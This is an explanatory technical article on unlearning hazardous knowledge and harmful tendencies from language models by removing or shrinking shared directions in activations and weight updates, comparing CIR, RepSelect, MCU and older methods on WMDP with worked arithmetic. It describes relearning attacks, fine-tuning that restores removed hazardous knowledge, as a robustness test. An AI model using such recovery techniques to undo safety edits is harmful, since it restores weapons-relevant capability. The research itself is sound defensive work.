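# Selecting directions to remove when unlearning concepts from language model representations

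## What it means to remove a direction from a model's representations

Machine unlearning is the attempt to make a trained model lose something specific, such as a set of hazardous facts or a habit of flattering its users, while keeping its other abilities. The original motive was privacy, because people wanted developers to delete personal data that a model had already trained on. With large language models, the concern has widened to copyrighted text and to knowledge that would help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network. Retraining the model from scratch without the unwanted text usually costs too much, so researchers edit the trained model instead. In *SoK*, a survey of the field, Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) judge an unlearning method by how closely the edited model's outputs match those of a model retrained without the text. They also separate methods that aim to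 remove knowledge from the network from methods that only keep it out of the answers. The two can be hard to distinguish from the model's outputs, since a model that no longer gives an answer may still contain it.

One family of unlearning methods works on the long vectors of numbers that a model computes internally as it turns input text into output text. These methods suppress certain directions in the space of those vectors. A bad choice of directions can leave the unwanted knowledge in place or remove useful abilities.

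### What to forget and what to keep

Unlearning starts from a forget set of texts showing what the model should lose and a retain set showing what it should keep. In *RepSelect*, Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) used 567 sentences stating hazardous biological facts as one of their forget sets, with 1,000 ordinary web texts on biology as the retain set. To remove a tendency rather than knowledge, they paired each forget example with a similar retain example. For instance, one forget example is a request for ways to torture a small animal, together with a compliant answer, and its retain counterpart is nearly the same exchange, reworded to be about nurturing the animal. Closer matches leave fewer differences between the two sets other than the harm.

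Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) published a widely used test of hazardous knowledge, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, in *The WMDP Benchmark*. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security, each with four options, so guessing scores about 25%. In late 2026, *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* still used it to compare a new unlearning method with an older one.

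A ruined model would score low on such questions too, so researchers also measure disruption, which is damage to the model's other abilities. Sondej and colleagues compare the model's predictions before and after unlearning on 128 passages of WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of predictions agree and grows as they become more different. They stop each method once the divergence passes 0.01, so that they can compare all methods at the same level of damage. Many researchers also report accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects.

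The other check, the relearning test, is to fine-tune the unlearned model on related data and see how much of the removed knowledge comes back. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) unlearn a set of facts, fine-tune the resulting model on 80% of them, and then ask it about the other 20%. They split the facts so that the two parts overlap as little as possible. If accuracy on the 20% still recovers, the fine-tuning texts are unlikely to have taught the model those answers, and the unlearned weights probably still held them.

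### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. An activation is the vector the model computes for one token at one point in the network, often with several thousand entries. A direction is a vector of length one in the same space. The dot product of the two, found by multiplying matching entries and adding the results, gives the amount of the activation that lies along the direction. Researchers often assume that a model stores a feature, such as a topic or a tone, along a direction, so that a larger dot product means the feature is more strongly present.

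In *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, Sondej and Yang (2025) tried setting individual entries of an activation to zero instead of removing directions, and found this too coarse. A single entry usually helps encode several features at once, which is known as superposition, so zeroing it damages some features that matter as well as some that do not.

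Removing a direction v from an activation a means subtracting the part of a that lies along v:

a′ = a − (a·v)v

To remove the unit direction v = (0.6, 0.8, 0) from the representation a = (2, 1, 2), we first compute their dot product, 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 + 2 × 0 = 2. We then subtract 2v = (1.2, 1.6, 0) from a, which leaves a′ = (0.8, −0.6, 2). The dot product of a′ with v is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so a′ has no component along v. The part of a at right angles to v, which includes the third entry, is unchanged. We can remove several directions at right angles to one another by subtracting the component along each, or weaken a direction by subtracting only a fraction of its component.

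### How a removed direction drops out of a weight update

Much of a model's computation happens in linear layers, which multiply an incoming activation a by a weight matrix W to produce an output Wa. Training adjusts the weights to lower a number called the loss, which is ordinarily high when the model gives the actual next token a low probability. The simplest unlearning methods flip the sign of this loss, so that training makes the forget set less probable.

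For each token, the training procedure works backwards through the network and computes an output gradient g, the vector saying how the loss would change if the layer's output at that token changed. The update for the whole weight matrix then follows from the activations and the output gradients alone:

ΔW = Σₜ gₜ ⊗ aₜ

The sum runs over tokens t, and ⊗ is the outer product, a matrix containing the product of each entry of g with each entry of a. Training subtracts a small multiple of ΔW from W.

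When the layer later receives another activation x, the update changes its output in proportion to ΔWx = Σₜ gₜ(aₜ·x). This change is large whenever x resembles the activations that produced the update, which causes collateral damage. Sondej and Yang computed the update that makes a small Llama model forget that the capital of France is Paris, and compared it with the update for forgetting that the capital of Spain is Madrid. The cosine similarity of the two, which is 100% for updates pointing the same way and 0% for unrelated ones, was 84%. For facts of another kind, such as that water contains hydrogen, it was about 10% or less. Most of what the model computes just before "Paris" apparently concerns capitals, or the expectation that a name comes next, rather than France, and the model computes the same things for the sentence about Spain.

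Removing v from every activation before forming the products makes each a′ₜ·v zero, so ΔWv is also zero and the update does not change the layer's response to v. If an activation lies only partly along v, the update can still change the layer's output, but only through the activation's other components. Removing a direction from the output gradients prevents the update from changing the layer's output along that direction, for any input.

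### Principal component analysis

A standard way to find candidates for v in the formula is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a collection of vectors varies most. PCA first centres the vectors by subtracting their mean from each. The first principal component is the direction along which the centred vectors have the greatest variance, meaning the greatest average squared dot product with that direction. Each later component is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to all the earlier ones, until there are as many components as dimensions. The result is a list of directions ranked by variance, with the variance given for each.

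For example, the vectors (4, 2), (0, 2), (2, 3) and (2, 1) have a mean of (2, 2), and subtracting it centres them at (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The variance is (4 + 4)/4 = 2 along the horizontal axis and (1 + 1)/4 = 0.5 along the vertical axis. No slanted direction has more variance than the horizontal axis, so the horizontal axis is the first principal component, with 80% of the total variance, and the vertical axis is the second.

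In a language model, the vectors are activations, one for each token in a text. Xiao and colleagues stack them as the rows of a matrix, centre it, and apply singular value decomposition, a standard factorisation that returns the components in order of variance. They remove the top components along with the direction of the mean, which they treat as a "0th" component. The mean has to be removed separately because centring takes it out of the analysis but not out of the activations the model uses.

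### Erasing a concept and filtering an update

Researchers use the same subtraction for two opposite purposes, and the literature's talk of "removing directions" covers both.

To erase a concept, one chooses a direction v because it carries that concept, then removes v from the activations the model computes with on every text it processes. Alternatively, one edits the weights that write v so that no layer produces it. Erasure methods include linear erasure, which finds such directions from labelled examples, and methods that negate features found by a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few learned directions.

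Filtering the update means choosing a direction v because harmless text shares it, and removing it only from the vectors that make up the weight update ΔW. The model still computes with its full activations. Two recent methods, CIR and RepSelect, filter the update with an operation called collapse, which removes or shrinks a vector's component along chosen directions.

A small example shows how erasing v from a layer's input differs from filtering it out of a weight update. Suppose the layer has a single output with weights (1, 1, 1), a = (2, 1, 2) comes from a token in the forget set, and v = (0.6, 0.8, 0) as before. The layer outputs 5 for a and 1.4 for v alone. If we erase v, the layer receives a′ = (0.8, −0.6, 2) instead of a. If we instead train for one step, with an output gradient of 1 and a step size of 0.1, we subtract 0.1a from the weights, or 0.1a′ if we filter out v first.

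| What happens to v | Output for a | Output for v alone |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 5 | 1.4 |
| Erased from the activations | 2.2 | 0 |
| Left in an ordinary update | 4.1 | 1.2 |
| Filtered out of the update | 4.5 | 1.4 |

Erasing removes the layer's response to v, and filtering is the only one of the three edits that leaves that response unchanged. If v carries the steps for making a pathogen dangerous, we want to erase it, because filtering it out of the update would protect the knowledge we meant to remove. Filtering is the right choice if v carries the general idea of a capital city, since erasing it would harm every sentence about capitals. A list of directions to remove is therefore of little use without knowing which vectors to remove them from. The column for a also shows that the filtered step lowers the output less than the ordinary one, so the same amount of forgetting takes a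 larger step.

### Unlearning without choosing directions

The best-known representation methods of 2024 made no such choice. Li and colleagues published one of them alongside their benchmark, under the name Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). It draws a random direction u once, keeps it fixed, and trains the model so that activations on the forget set move towards a multiple of it. Writing h(t) for the activation of token t at one chosen layer, the forget loss is the average over tokens of

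‖h(t) − c·u‖²

where c is a number that sets how long the target vector is. A retain loss, the squared distance between new and original activations on the retain set, holds the model in place on other text. Later layers then receive a vector with no connection to the hazardous question. Dang, Pham and colleagues, in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, argue that this lowers the model's confidence in every token it goes on to produce, which is why the answers come out wrong or nonsensical. They also found that the forget loss fails to converge when the activations are longer than c, so RMU with a fixed c works poorly in middle and later layers.

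Circuit Breakers, from Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, does away with the random target, which Zou and colleagues considered neither necessary nor optimal. Its forget loss is

ReLU(cos(h(t), h₀(t)))

where h₀(t) is the activation in the original model, cos is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Training thus turns each activation away from its original orientation until the two stand at right angles, and then stops. A retain loss works against this on harmless text, with a weight that grows over the run. Sondej and Yang point out a loophole: adding a large unrelated vector lowers the cosine just as well as removing the original content does, and in their experiments methods with this loss did tend to inflate the activations.

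Both forget losses act on the whole activation, including whatever it has in common with ordinary text. The gradient of the RMU loss is proportional to h − c·u, which contains all of h. In Circuit Breakers, the cosine depends on the dot product of the new and old activations. For our a = (2, 1, 2), that product starts at 9, of which the part along v contributes 4. Training can lower the loss by reducing that 4 as readily as the other 5. Neither forget loss treats v differently for being shared, so only the retain loss can protect it.

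How well that defence works depends on the retain set. On Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, RMU cut accuracy on the WMDP biosecurity questions from 63.7% to 31.2%, while overall MMLU fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. But scores dropped sharply on the MMLU subjects nearest to the target, virology and computer security. Li and colleagues attributed this to using general Wikipedia text as the retain set, which does not mark where hazardous knowledge ends. Xiao and colleagues later ran RMU on Llama-3.1-8B with retain texts from the same field as the forget set. Accuracy fell from 57.6% to 28.7% on the cybersecurity questions and from 65.1% to 52.8% on MMLU. Some of the MMLU loss may come from the retain texts, since Li and colleagues had found that RMU does better when the retain and forget sets have little in common. After the relearning test, accuracy on the cybersecurity questions was back at 54.6%.

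## Finding shared directions with principal component analysis

The updates for forgetting the capitals of France and Spain have a cosine similarity of 84% because both their output gradients g and their activations a are similar. Each update is an outer product g ⊗ a, and the cosine similarity of two outer products is the cosine similarity of their gradients multiplied by that of their activations, so it is zero if either pair of vectors is orthogonal. Two cosines of about 92% would give 84%. Sondej and colleagues compared the first 40 entries of these vectors at a middle layer of Llama-3.2-1B and found nearly the same pattern for both facts.

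Suppose the first entry of an activation represents the expectation of a capital city, the second represents France and the third Spain. The sentence about Paris might then give (3, 1, 0) and the sentence about Madrid (3, 0, 1). An update computed from the Paris activation changes the layer's output for the Paris sentence in proportion to 3 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 10, and for the Madrid sentence in proportion to 3 × 3 = 9. If we set the first entry to zero while computing the update, these numbers become 1 and 0. The update then doesn't change the output for the Madrid sentence, but it needs a step size ten times as large to have the same effect on the Paris sentence.

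The overlap depends on wording as well as meaning. The English update has a similarity of only about 50% with the updates for the same fact about France in German or Spanish, where the word for "is" resembles the English one. The similarity is weak for Russian and Portuguese. So the English sentence about Madrid is closer to the English sentence about Paris than a translation of the Paris sentence is. Sondej and colleagues conclude that making a model forget a fact in Russian would require unlearning it in Russian too.

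### From single weights to directions

The same group first tried to protect shared knowledge one weight at a time. Their June 2025 progress report, *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective [Progress Report]*, describes Disruption Masking, which changes a weight only if the unlearning gradient and a gradient computed on retain examples have the same sign there, so that each change serves both unlearning and retention. It did better than A-GEM, a continual-learning technique that removes the part of the unlearning update that lies along the retain gradient.

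Masking single weights ignores the structure of the update. In g ⊗ a, where g is the output gradient and a is the activation, the weight in row i and column j changes by the ith entry of g times the jth entry of a. If the jth entry of a represents something shared with other facts, it affects the whole jth column of the update. A shared entry of g likewise affects a whole row, so damage to other facts appears along entire rows and columns.

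Sondej and colleagues tested what this means for filtering. They computed the update for forgetting "The capital of France is Paris" and measured, in one weight matrix, how much the forgetting transferred to the paraphrase "France's capital is Paris" and how much it disrupted the fact about Madrid. They wanted the transfer without the disruption, and used a third fact, that the capital of Italy is Rome, to decide what to filter out. Masking the individual weights that mattered for Rome removed much of the disruption but missed some, because the weights that matter for Rome and Madrid do not match exactly. The affected rows and columns are more alike, and masking whole rows and columns instead lowered the ratio of disruption to transfer from 33% to 5%. This result is for one fact in one matrix, so the size of the gain may differ for other facts, but the stripes follow from the outer product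 and will occur in any linear layer.

Removing a column of the update is the same as setting one entry to zero in every activation, and removing a row does the same to every output gradient. Either way, we remove a direction that lies along a coordinate axis. Since single entries usually mix several features, it makes sense to allow directions that point anywhere, and principal component analysis gives a ranked list of them.

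### Collapse of Irrelevant Representations

Sondej and Yang built this into CIR. Their method edits the weight matrices of the model's MLP modules, the blocks in each layer that process every token separately and that seem to hold most of a model's factual associations. For each matrix it works as follows:

1. Run the forget set through the model, compute the forget loss, and store the activation a and output gradient g of each token at that matrix.
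2. Compute the mean and the top principal components of the stored activations, and separately those of the stored output gradients.
3. Remove 24 of these directions from each activation and 36 from each output gradient, with the mean counted as component zero. This gives a′ and g′.
4. Form the update from the products g′ ⊗ a′ and apply it to the weights.

CIR recomputes the directions in each epoch (each pass over the forget set) because the activations change as the weights do. One experiment in *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective [Progress Report]* provides some evidence that this matters. The researchers located the weights behind an unwanted capability only at the start and kept attacking the same ones. This worked well early in the run, but later the selection seemed out of date.

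The stored vectors took up to 48 GB of memory in Sondej and Yang's experiments, but the method is quick. Unlearning 112 biological facts took 251 seconds on a single graphics processor, not counting evaluations.

CIR also has its own forget loss, called MLP breaking. It acts on the output of an MLP module, where h(t) is the current output for token t and h₀(t) the output in the original model:

ReLU(h(t)·h₀(t))

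Training lowers the dot product of the two vectors until it reaches zero. Adding an unrelated vector at right angles to h₀(t) can lower the Circuit Breakers loss, but it doesn't lower the MLP breaking loss because it leaves the dot product unchanged.

However, like the losses of RMU and Circuit Breakers, it acts on both shared and specific content, so the filter has to provide the selectivity.

Sondej and Yang tested both losses with the filter in five ranges of layers in Llama-3.1-8B, without training on a retain set. MLP breaking left less cybersecurity knowledge after relearning in all five ranges. In layers 6 to 12, for example, accuracy was 37.4% with MLP breaking and 43.7% with the Circuit Breakers loss. Without the filter, the Circuit Breakers loss gave 57.2%, so most of the improvement in those layers came from the filter.

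### Why common directions should be the irrelevant ones

CIR never checks what a direction represents. It assumes that whatever is common among the forget texts is irrelevant to the facts they state, and it uses variance to find what is common. To see why variance can serve this purpose, take a feature that is either absent from an activation or present with strength s, and suppose it is present in a fraction p of the tokens. The variance it contributes is

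p(1 − p)s²

Sondej and Yang's main set of biological facts had 144 entries. If all the facts take up the same number of tokens, a feature that is active throughout the sentences about one fact and nowhere else has a variance of about 0.007s². A feature present in half of the tokens, such as a general notion of viruses, has a variance of 0.25s², about 36 times as much. The top components therefore tend to contain general biology, and removing them leaves the update with the details of particular facts.

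The formula also shows why the mean needs separate treatment. If a feature is present at the same strength in every token, p is 1 and the variance is zero, so PCA does not detect it. For example, the activations (5, 1) and (5, −1) have mean (5, 0), and all of their variance lies along the vertical axis. Removing only the first principal component turns both into (5, 0), which is the part they share. Removing the direction of the mean instead leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1).

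Sondej and Yang expected the assumption to hold for knowledge but not for tendencies such as deceptiveness, where all the forget texts may share the harmful feature.

The wording of the forget set also matters, because the directions come from it. For the tests of hazardous knowledge, Sondej and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write short sentences that state only the facts. They found that an earlier set of paraphrases, which padded the same facts with remarks about the need for oversight and careful consideration, led to more disruption. They also generated 20 sentences for each fact but used only three, because using more made the unlearning worse. They suspect that the first sentences were better.

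### RepSelect and soft collapse

RepSelect replaces the repeated passes of CIR with a single large step, and it does not store a vector for every token. It adds up the weight gradient for the whole forget set in one matrix G, using the ordinary next-token loss with its sign flipped. This matrix is the same size as the weight matrix, however many tokens go into it. Singular value decomposition then splits it into a sum of simple parts:

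G = Σᵢ sᵢ uᵢ ⊗ vᵢ

Each vᵢ is a direction in activation space, and each uᵢ is a direction in output-gradient space. The singular value sᵢ is the size of the i-th part of the update, and the parts are ordered from largest to smallest.

These directions are similar but not identical to principal components. PCA weights every token equally, whereas a token with an output gradient near zero contributes almost nothing to G. Tokens that share a direction reinforce one another along it in G when their output gradients are also similar. RepSelect thus ranks directions by their share of the proposed edit rather than by how much the activations vary along them. On the biological facts with Llama-3.1-8B, Sondej and colleagues found that the subspace of the top 50 directions from G overlapped 65% with that of the top 50 principal components of the activations.

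RepSelect takes the top k = 512 directions and shrinks the update along each one instead of removing it. It multiplies the component along vᵢ by sₖ/sᵢ, the smallest of the k singular values divided by that direction's own. For any matrix M, the collapse on the activation side is

M′ = M − Σᵢ (1 − sₖ/sᵢ)(Mvᵢ) ⊗ vᵢ

with the sum running over the top k directions. RepSelect then does the same on the gradient side with the directions uᵢ. Here is the calculation for an update with k = 4 and singular values of 8, 4, 2 and 1:

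| Singular value | Factor | After collapsing one side | After collapsing both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1/8 | 1 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Collapsing one side makes the four parts equal, and collapsing both reverses their order by size. After both are collapsed, the part that was largest falls from 64/85, or 75%, of the update's squared size to about 1%. Directions below the top k keep their original size, so a fifth singular value of 0.5 would stay at 0.5. The filtered update is therefore strongest around the kth direction and weaker on either side.

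The last step subtracts a multiple of the filtered update from the weights:

W ← W − αG′

Since G′ does not depend on α, one can compute it once and then try different strengths until the disruption reaches the chosen limit. Sondej and colleagues searched this way when comparing collapse designs, and each run took 3 to 20 minutes, mostly spent on the relearning test. They also tried spreading the unlearning over several epochs, but this was unstable with the flipped loss, and with a gentler loss it did not consistently improve on the single step.

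In the version used for the main results, RepSelect builds the update from the forget set alone, which supplies both the gradient and the directions to shrink. The method can therefore choose those directions only by how common they are within the forget set. Sondej and colleagues now recommend a variant that takes the directions from the retain set instead.

### Bringing the behaviour out first

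A gradient reflects only what the model is currently computing. If a chat model has learned to refuse cruel requests, its activations on a cruel answer may contain little information about how it would produce one, and an update built from them may miss the relevant weights. The same problem can arise during unlearning. *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective [Progress Report]* hypothesizes that early steps hide a capability, after which backpropagation no longer finds the weights that store it.

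RepSelect therefore begins with an elicitation step. It attaches a LoRA adapter, a pair of narrow matrices whose product is added to W, to each MLP weight matrix W. It trains only these adapters, for one epoch, to make the forget set more probable, which is the opposite of the final aim. It keeps them in place while it adds up G, then removes them and applies the filtered step to the original weights.

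Sondej and colleagues found that leaving out this step made no difference on the hazardous biology and cybersecurity facts. On their other three datasets, which cover sycophancy, animal abuse and facts about famous people, leaving it out removed between 14% and 66% of the improvement from unlearning. They explain that a model readily outputs hazardous facts it has learned but normally suppresses harmful tendencies. This would explain the results for sycophancy and animal abuse. It is less clear why eliciting facts about famous people should help, since models presumably output those readily too.

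Elicitation also changes which directions rank highest. On Llama-3.1-8B, the top 50 directions found with the adapters overlapped by only about half with the top 50 found without them. But the change was as large for the biological facts, where elicitation did not affect the outcome, as for sycophancy, so a large change in the directions does not necessarily mean the new ones are better to remove.

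The top directions depend fairly little on how the adapters are trained. An adapter's rank sets how narrow its two matrices are. Changing the rank from 8 to 2 or 32 altered the top directions about as much as changing the random seed did, with overlaps of around 90%. Training for two to four times as long, or with a third of the learning rate, left overlaps of 77% to 88%. Tripling the learning rate made training diverge, and the resulting directions had almost nothing in common with the usual ones.

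### Filtering inside the loss

Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), by Xiao and colleagues, filters earlier than CIR and RepSelect. Those two methods let the forget loss act on everything and then remove the shared part from the update. MCU removes the shared part from the activations before they enter the forget loss, so changing that part does not lower the loss.

MCU first runs the original model on the forget set and computes the mean and principal components of its MLP outputs in each layer. It keeps K directions, namely that of the mean and the top K − 1 components. During training it removes these directions from the output vectors and computes the forget loss on what remains. With P standing for the removal, MLP breaking becomes

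ReLU(Ph(t)·Ph₀(t))

and its gradient with respect to h(t) is Ph₀(t), which has no component along any of the K directions. For the earlier vector (2, 1, 2) and shared direction v = (0.6, 0.8, 0), the dot product now starts at 5 instead of 9, and only changes at right angles to v can lower it. The same projection works with RMU and other losses on activations.

MCU's protection is narrower than CIR's. MCU removes shared directions from the gradient at the point where the loss acts, but it does not change the activations that enter each weight matrix. An update built from those activations can still change the model's output on any text that shares them, along the directions MCU does not remove.

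This fits what Xiao and colleagues found with RMU on the cybersecurity questions. They stopped each method when accuracy on those questions had fallen to roughly 28%. At that point, the MMLU score was 52.8% with RMU alone, 49.3% with MCU added, and 64.1% with CIR added. MCU didn't help preserve general ability here, while CIR preserved nearly all of it. MCU mainly adds resistance to relearning. The two methods can also be used together, with MCU shaping the loss and CIR filtering the resulting update, and Xiao and colleagues got some of their best results this way.

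### Choosing the settings

The three methods differ in almost every setting:

| | CIR | RepSelect | MCU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the directions | Activations and output gradients | Summed weight gradient | MLP outputs of the original model |
| Number of directions | 24 for activations, 36 for gradients | 512 on each side | 8 or 32, including the mean |
| Treatment of the mean | Removed as component zero | No centring, so no separate step | Removed as component zero |
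| Strength | Full removal | Shrinks larger components more | Full removal |
| Where the filter acts | Each token's activation and gradient | Summed update | Inside the forget loss |
| When it finds the directions | Every epoch | Once | Once |

The number of directions needs little tuning once it is large enough. Sondej and Yang found that removing only the mean performed poorly in CIR. Xiao and colleagues varied K from 2 to 32 while using CIR and MCU together. Accuracy after relearning stayed between 31% and 33% on the cybersecurity questions. On the biology questions, it was 36.7% at K = 2 but between 24% and 26%, about the level of guessing, from K = 4 upwards. General ability hardly changed. For RepSelect, Sondej and colleagues report that results kept improving up to 128 directions and then changed little up to 1,024.

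Soft collapse is probably part of why RepSelect can use so many directions. Activations in Llama-3.1-8B have 4,096 entries, so 512 directions are an eighth of the space, and removing them entirely could remove much that is specific to the forget set. Under soft collapse, a direction whose singular value is close to the smallest of the 512 keeps nearly all of its weight, so including it by mistake does little harm. The ablations of RepSelect compare two strengths of soft collapse, dividing by the singular values or by their squares. They do not compare soft collapse with full removal, so the case for soft collapse rests mostly on this reasoning.

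The evidence for removing the mean is mixed. Xiao and colleagues call it critical, and on the biology questions it was. Accuracy after relearning was 26.4% when MCU removed the mean and 35.4% when it used principal components alone, which was worse than the 29.7% for CIR without MCU. On the cybersecurity questions, the two versions of MCU had nearly the same accuracy, at 31.6% and 31.7%. Xiao and colleagues report a larger advantage there because they measure the rise in accuracy during relearning, and the version that removed the mean started from a higher accuracy. Removing the mean seems a sensible default, since it did no harm in either test and prevented a bad result in one.

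A third option is to skip the centring and apply singular value decomposition to the raw activations. For the vectors (5, 1) and (5, −1), this puts the horizontal axis first, because the squared entries add up to 50 along it and only 2 along the vertical axis. The decomposition therefore captures the shared part without a separate step. In the tests by Xiao and colleagues, this version reached 31.1% on cybersecurity and 29.2% on biology, matching the version with a separate mean on one set and falling short of it on the other. RepSelect also skips the centring, but it decomposes gradients instead of activations.

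The remaining choice is whether to filter activations, output gradients or both. Sondej and colleagues found that the flipped loss failed to unlearn within the disruption limit without any collapse, and that collapsing both sides beat collapsing either one. When the directions come from the forget set, this comparison shows that a stronger collapse works better, but it cannot show that both sides matter. The matrix G is a sum of pairs uᵢ ⊗ vᵢ, so shrinking it along vᵢ or along uᵢ gives exactly the same result, as the third column of the worked example illustrates. Collapsing the second side only applies the same factors again, so squaring the factors on one side would give the same update.

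Filtering the activations and filtering the output gradients give different results when the directions come from other data. With directions from the retain set and the stronger, squared collapse, filtering both beat filtering either one alone in 14 of 15 combinations of model and dataset. Filtering only the output gradients barely helped, so the activations are the better choice if memory or time allows only one.

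## What happened when models were unlearned this way

Any unlearning method can make a model forget more by damaging it more, so a fair comparison has to hold something fixed. In their tests of RepSelect, Sondej and colleagues held the damage fixed. Xiao and colleagues ran each method until the model had forgotten roughly the same amount, then compared how much came back. Sondej and Yang set the damage limit thirty times as high for the other methods as for CIR. The filtered methods did better under all three designs.

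### Forgetting within a limit on damage

Sondej and Yang tested CIR on Llama-3.1-8B with 112 biology and 165 cybersecurity questions from WMDP, all of which the model could answer better than by guessing. They stopped CIR once the loss on WikiText had risen by 0.1%. They compared CIR with two existing methods, Circuit Breakers and Gradient Difference, which raises the loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set. Under the same limit, neither method lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point, so Sondej and Yang raised the limit for both to 3%. They then put each unlearned model through 100 epochs of the relearning test.

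CIR lowered accuracy after relearning more than 30 times as much as Circuit Breakers, the better baseline. This ratio is very sensitive to small changes in the Circuit Breakers result. If CIR lowered accuracy by 35 points, from 60% to the guessing level of 25%, a ratio above 30 would mean that Circuit Breakers lowered it by little more than one point. Sondej and Yang's abstract on the website of NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, gives a ratio of 30 for biology but only 6 for cybersecurity.

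The advantage did not depend on CIR's optional training on a retain set. Sondej and Yang compared five layer ranges without that training, with damage limited to 0.5%. After relearning, accuracy on the cybersecurity questions was 55.2% to 57.3% with the unfiltered Circuit Breakers loss, close to that of the unedited model, and 37.4% to 48.2% with CIR and MLP breaking.

Sondej and Yang also followed 50 unlearning runs, using several variants of CIR, to see when forgetting becomes reversible. They recorded each run's accuracy when its retain loss had risen by 0.1%, continued unlearning, and then fine-tuned the model. Relearning restored accuracy to at most the recorded level. The forgetting that happened before the 0.1% mark therefore survived, but relearning usually reversed any that happened later. They found the 0.1% threshold by trial and error, as the highest one at which this pattern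 held, so it may well differ for another model or dataset.

In a stricter comparison, Sondej and colleagues held RepSelect and five baselines to their 0.01 limit on divergence and gave each method 30 attempts to find good settings for each of 15 combinations of model and dataset. The baselines included RMU, Gradient Difference and negative preference optimisation (NPO), which treats the forget texts as rejected answers and trains the model away from them. The models were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which sends each token through only some of its weights. Three of the five datasets contain knowledge: WMDP's biology facts, its cybersecurity facts, and RWKU, a benchmark about famous people.

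The score was the probability that the model gives each token of the correct answer, averaged over held-out questions. These are the results for the biology facts on Llama-3.1-8B:

| | Before relearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 16.0% | 16.8% |
| NPO | 13.7% | 14.8% |
| RepSelect | 2.0% | 3.8% |

Because the score is per token, differences compound over an answer. At these averages, the RepSelect model is about 1,700 times less likely than the original to produce a five-token answer.

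Relearning reversed little of NPO's unlearning because NPO had unlearned little before reaching the damage limit. The table is thus strong evidence that RepSelect unlearns more for the same damage, and weaker evidence that its unlearning better withstands relearning. Across all 15 combinations, RepSelect's reduction in answer probability after relearning was 4 to 40 times that of the best baseline, with a median of 10. In an abstract on the website of another conference, ICML, Sondej and colleagues report 4 to 50 times for four models. The main results average the ten best attempts out of 30, which makes every method look better. At the median attempt, most baselines barely unlearned, while RepSelect kept most of its advantage.

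A model that gives a low probability to one wording of an answer may still be able to give the answer in other words, so Sondej and colleagues also let the models write freely and measured the share of the correct answer's words that appeared. After relearning, this share was 28.3% for the original model, 25.2% for NPO and 16.9% for RepSelect. When continuing ordinary biology texts, the RepSelect model matched the real text almost as well as the original model did, at 30.8% against 31.3%.

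RepSelect became less selective when the damage limit was loosened too far. At a divergence of 0.3, thirty times the usual limit, it reduced the answer probability after relearning to 0.5%, but MMLU accuracy fell from 71.3% to 49.4%. With limits up to 0.03, MMLU accuracy stayed between 68.7% and 70.4%. The baselines never reduced the answer probability below 11%, even at the loosest limit.

### How much knowledge came back

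Xiao and colleagues let each method continue until accuracy on the forget questions approached the guessing level, so their experiments test more directly whether forgetting lasts. The unfiltered methods damaged general ability far more in reaching that level. The experiments covered the two WMDP subjects and Years, a set of questions about the dates of twentieth-century events. The table gives accuracy after the relearning test.

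| Method | Cybersecurity | Biology | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no unlearning | 57.6% | 64.0% | 68.4% |
| RMU | 54.6% | 49.8% | 64.3% |
| RMU + MCU | 53.9% | 48.7% | 54.9% |
| RMU + CIR | 50.5% | 47.6% | 37.4% |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 43.3% | 39.5% | 33.7% |
| MLP breaking | 55.8% | 58.8% | 51.5% |
| MLP breaking + MCU | 52.0% | 57.5% | 49.5% |
| MLP breaking + CIR | 37.2% | 29.7% | 39.4% |
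| MLP breaking + CIR + MCU | 31.6% | 26.4% | 30.9% |

Without a filter, relearning restored most of the knowledge. MLP breaking had lowered accuracy on the biology questions to 29.9%, and relearning raised it to 58.8%. CIR made the largest difference, lowering the final accuracy of MLP breaking by 12 to 29 points. MCU without CIR helped by less than four points in five of six comparisons. Adding MCU to CIR lowered final accuracy by a further 3 to 9 points in all six.

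The runs did not all start relearning from the same accuracy, so Xiao and colleagues also compared saved models that had forgotten equally well. On the cybersecurity questions, relearning raised accuracy from 23.6% to 38.9% for a model unlearned with CIR alone, and from 23.9% to 32.6% for one unlearned with both CIR and MCU. The second model took 208 training steps to reach its starting point, compared with 96 for the first. When they repeated the test with Gemma2-9B and Qwen3-8B, MCU also lowered accuracy after relearning by 5 to 10 points on the two WMDP subjects.

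Xiao and colleagues also improved on CIR without selecting directions in the loss, by combining it with sharpness-aware minimisation, which computes each unlearning step at slightly perturbed weights so that the result is less sensitive to later changes. This combination ended at 28.5% on cybersecurity, better than MCU's 31.6%, but MCU did better on the other two datasets.

Sondej and Yang developed CIR, and both also worked on RepSelect. Xiao and colleagues are a separate team, so their results are a valuable replication. They confirm that CIR preserves general ability and resists relearning, and that removing top components in a different way adds to the effect. But they took their WMDP questions and forget texts from Sondej and Yang, so any weakness in that data affects both groups' results. For example, the questions may be partly guessable. Sondej and Yang asked a language model what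 the cybersecurity questions with the most recovery had in common, and it suggested that the correct option was often the most detailed one. Some of the apparent relearning could therefore be better guessing. RepSelect has no such replication in these experiments, because Xiao and colleagues compared their method only with CIR. The five baselines for RepSelect also include neither CIR nor MCU.

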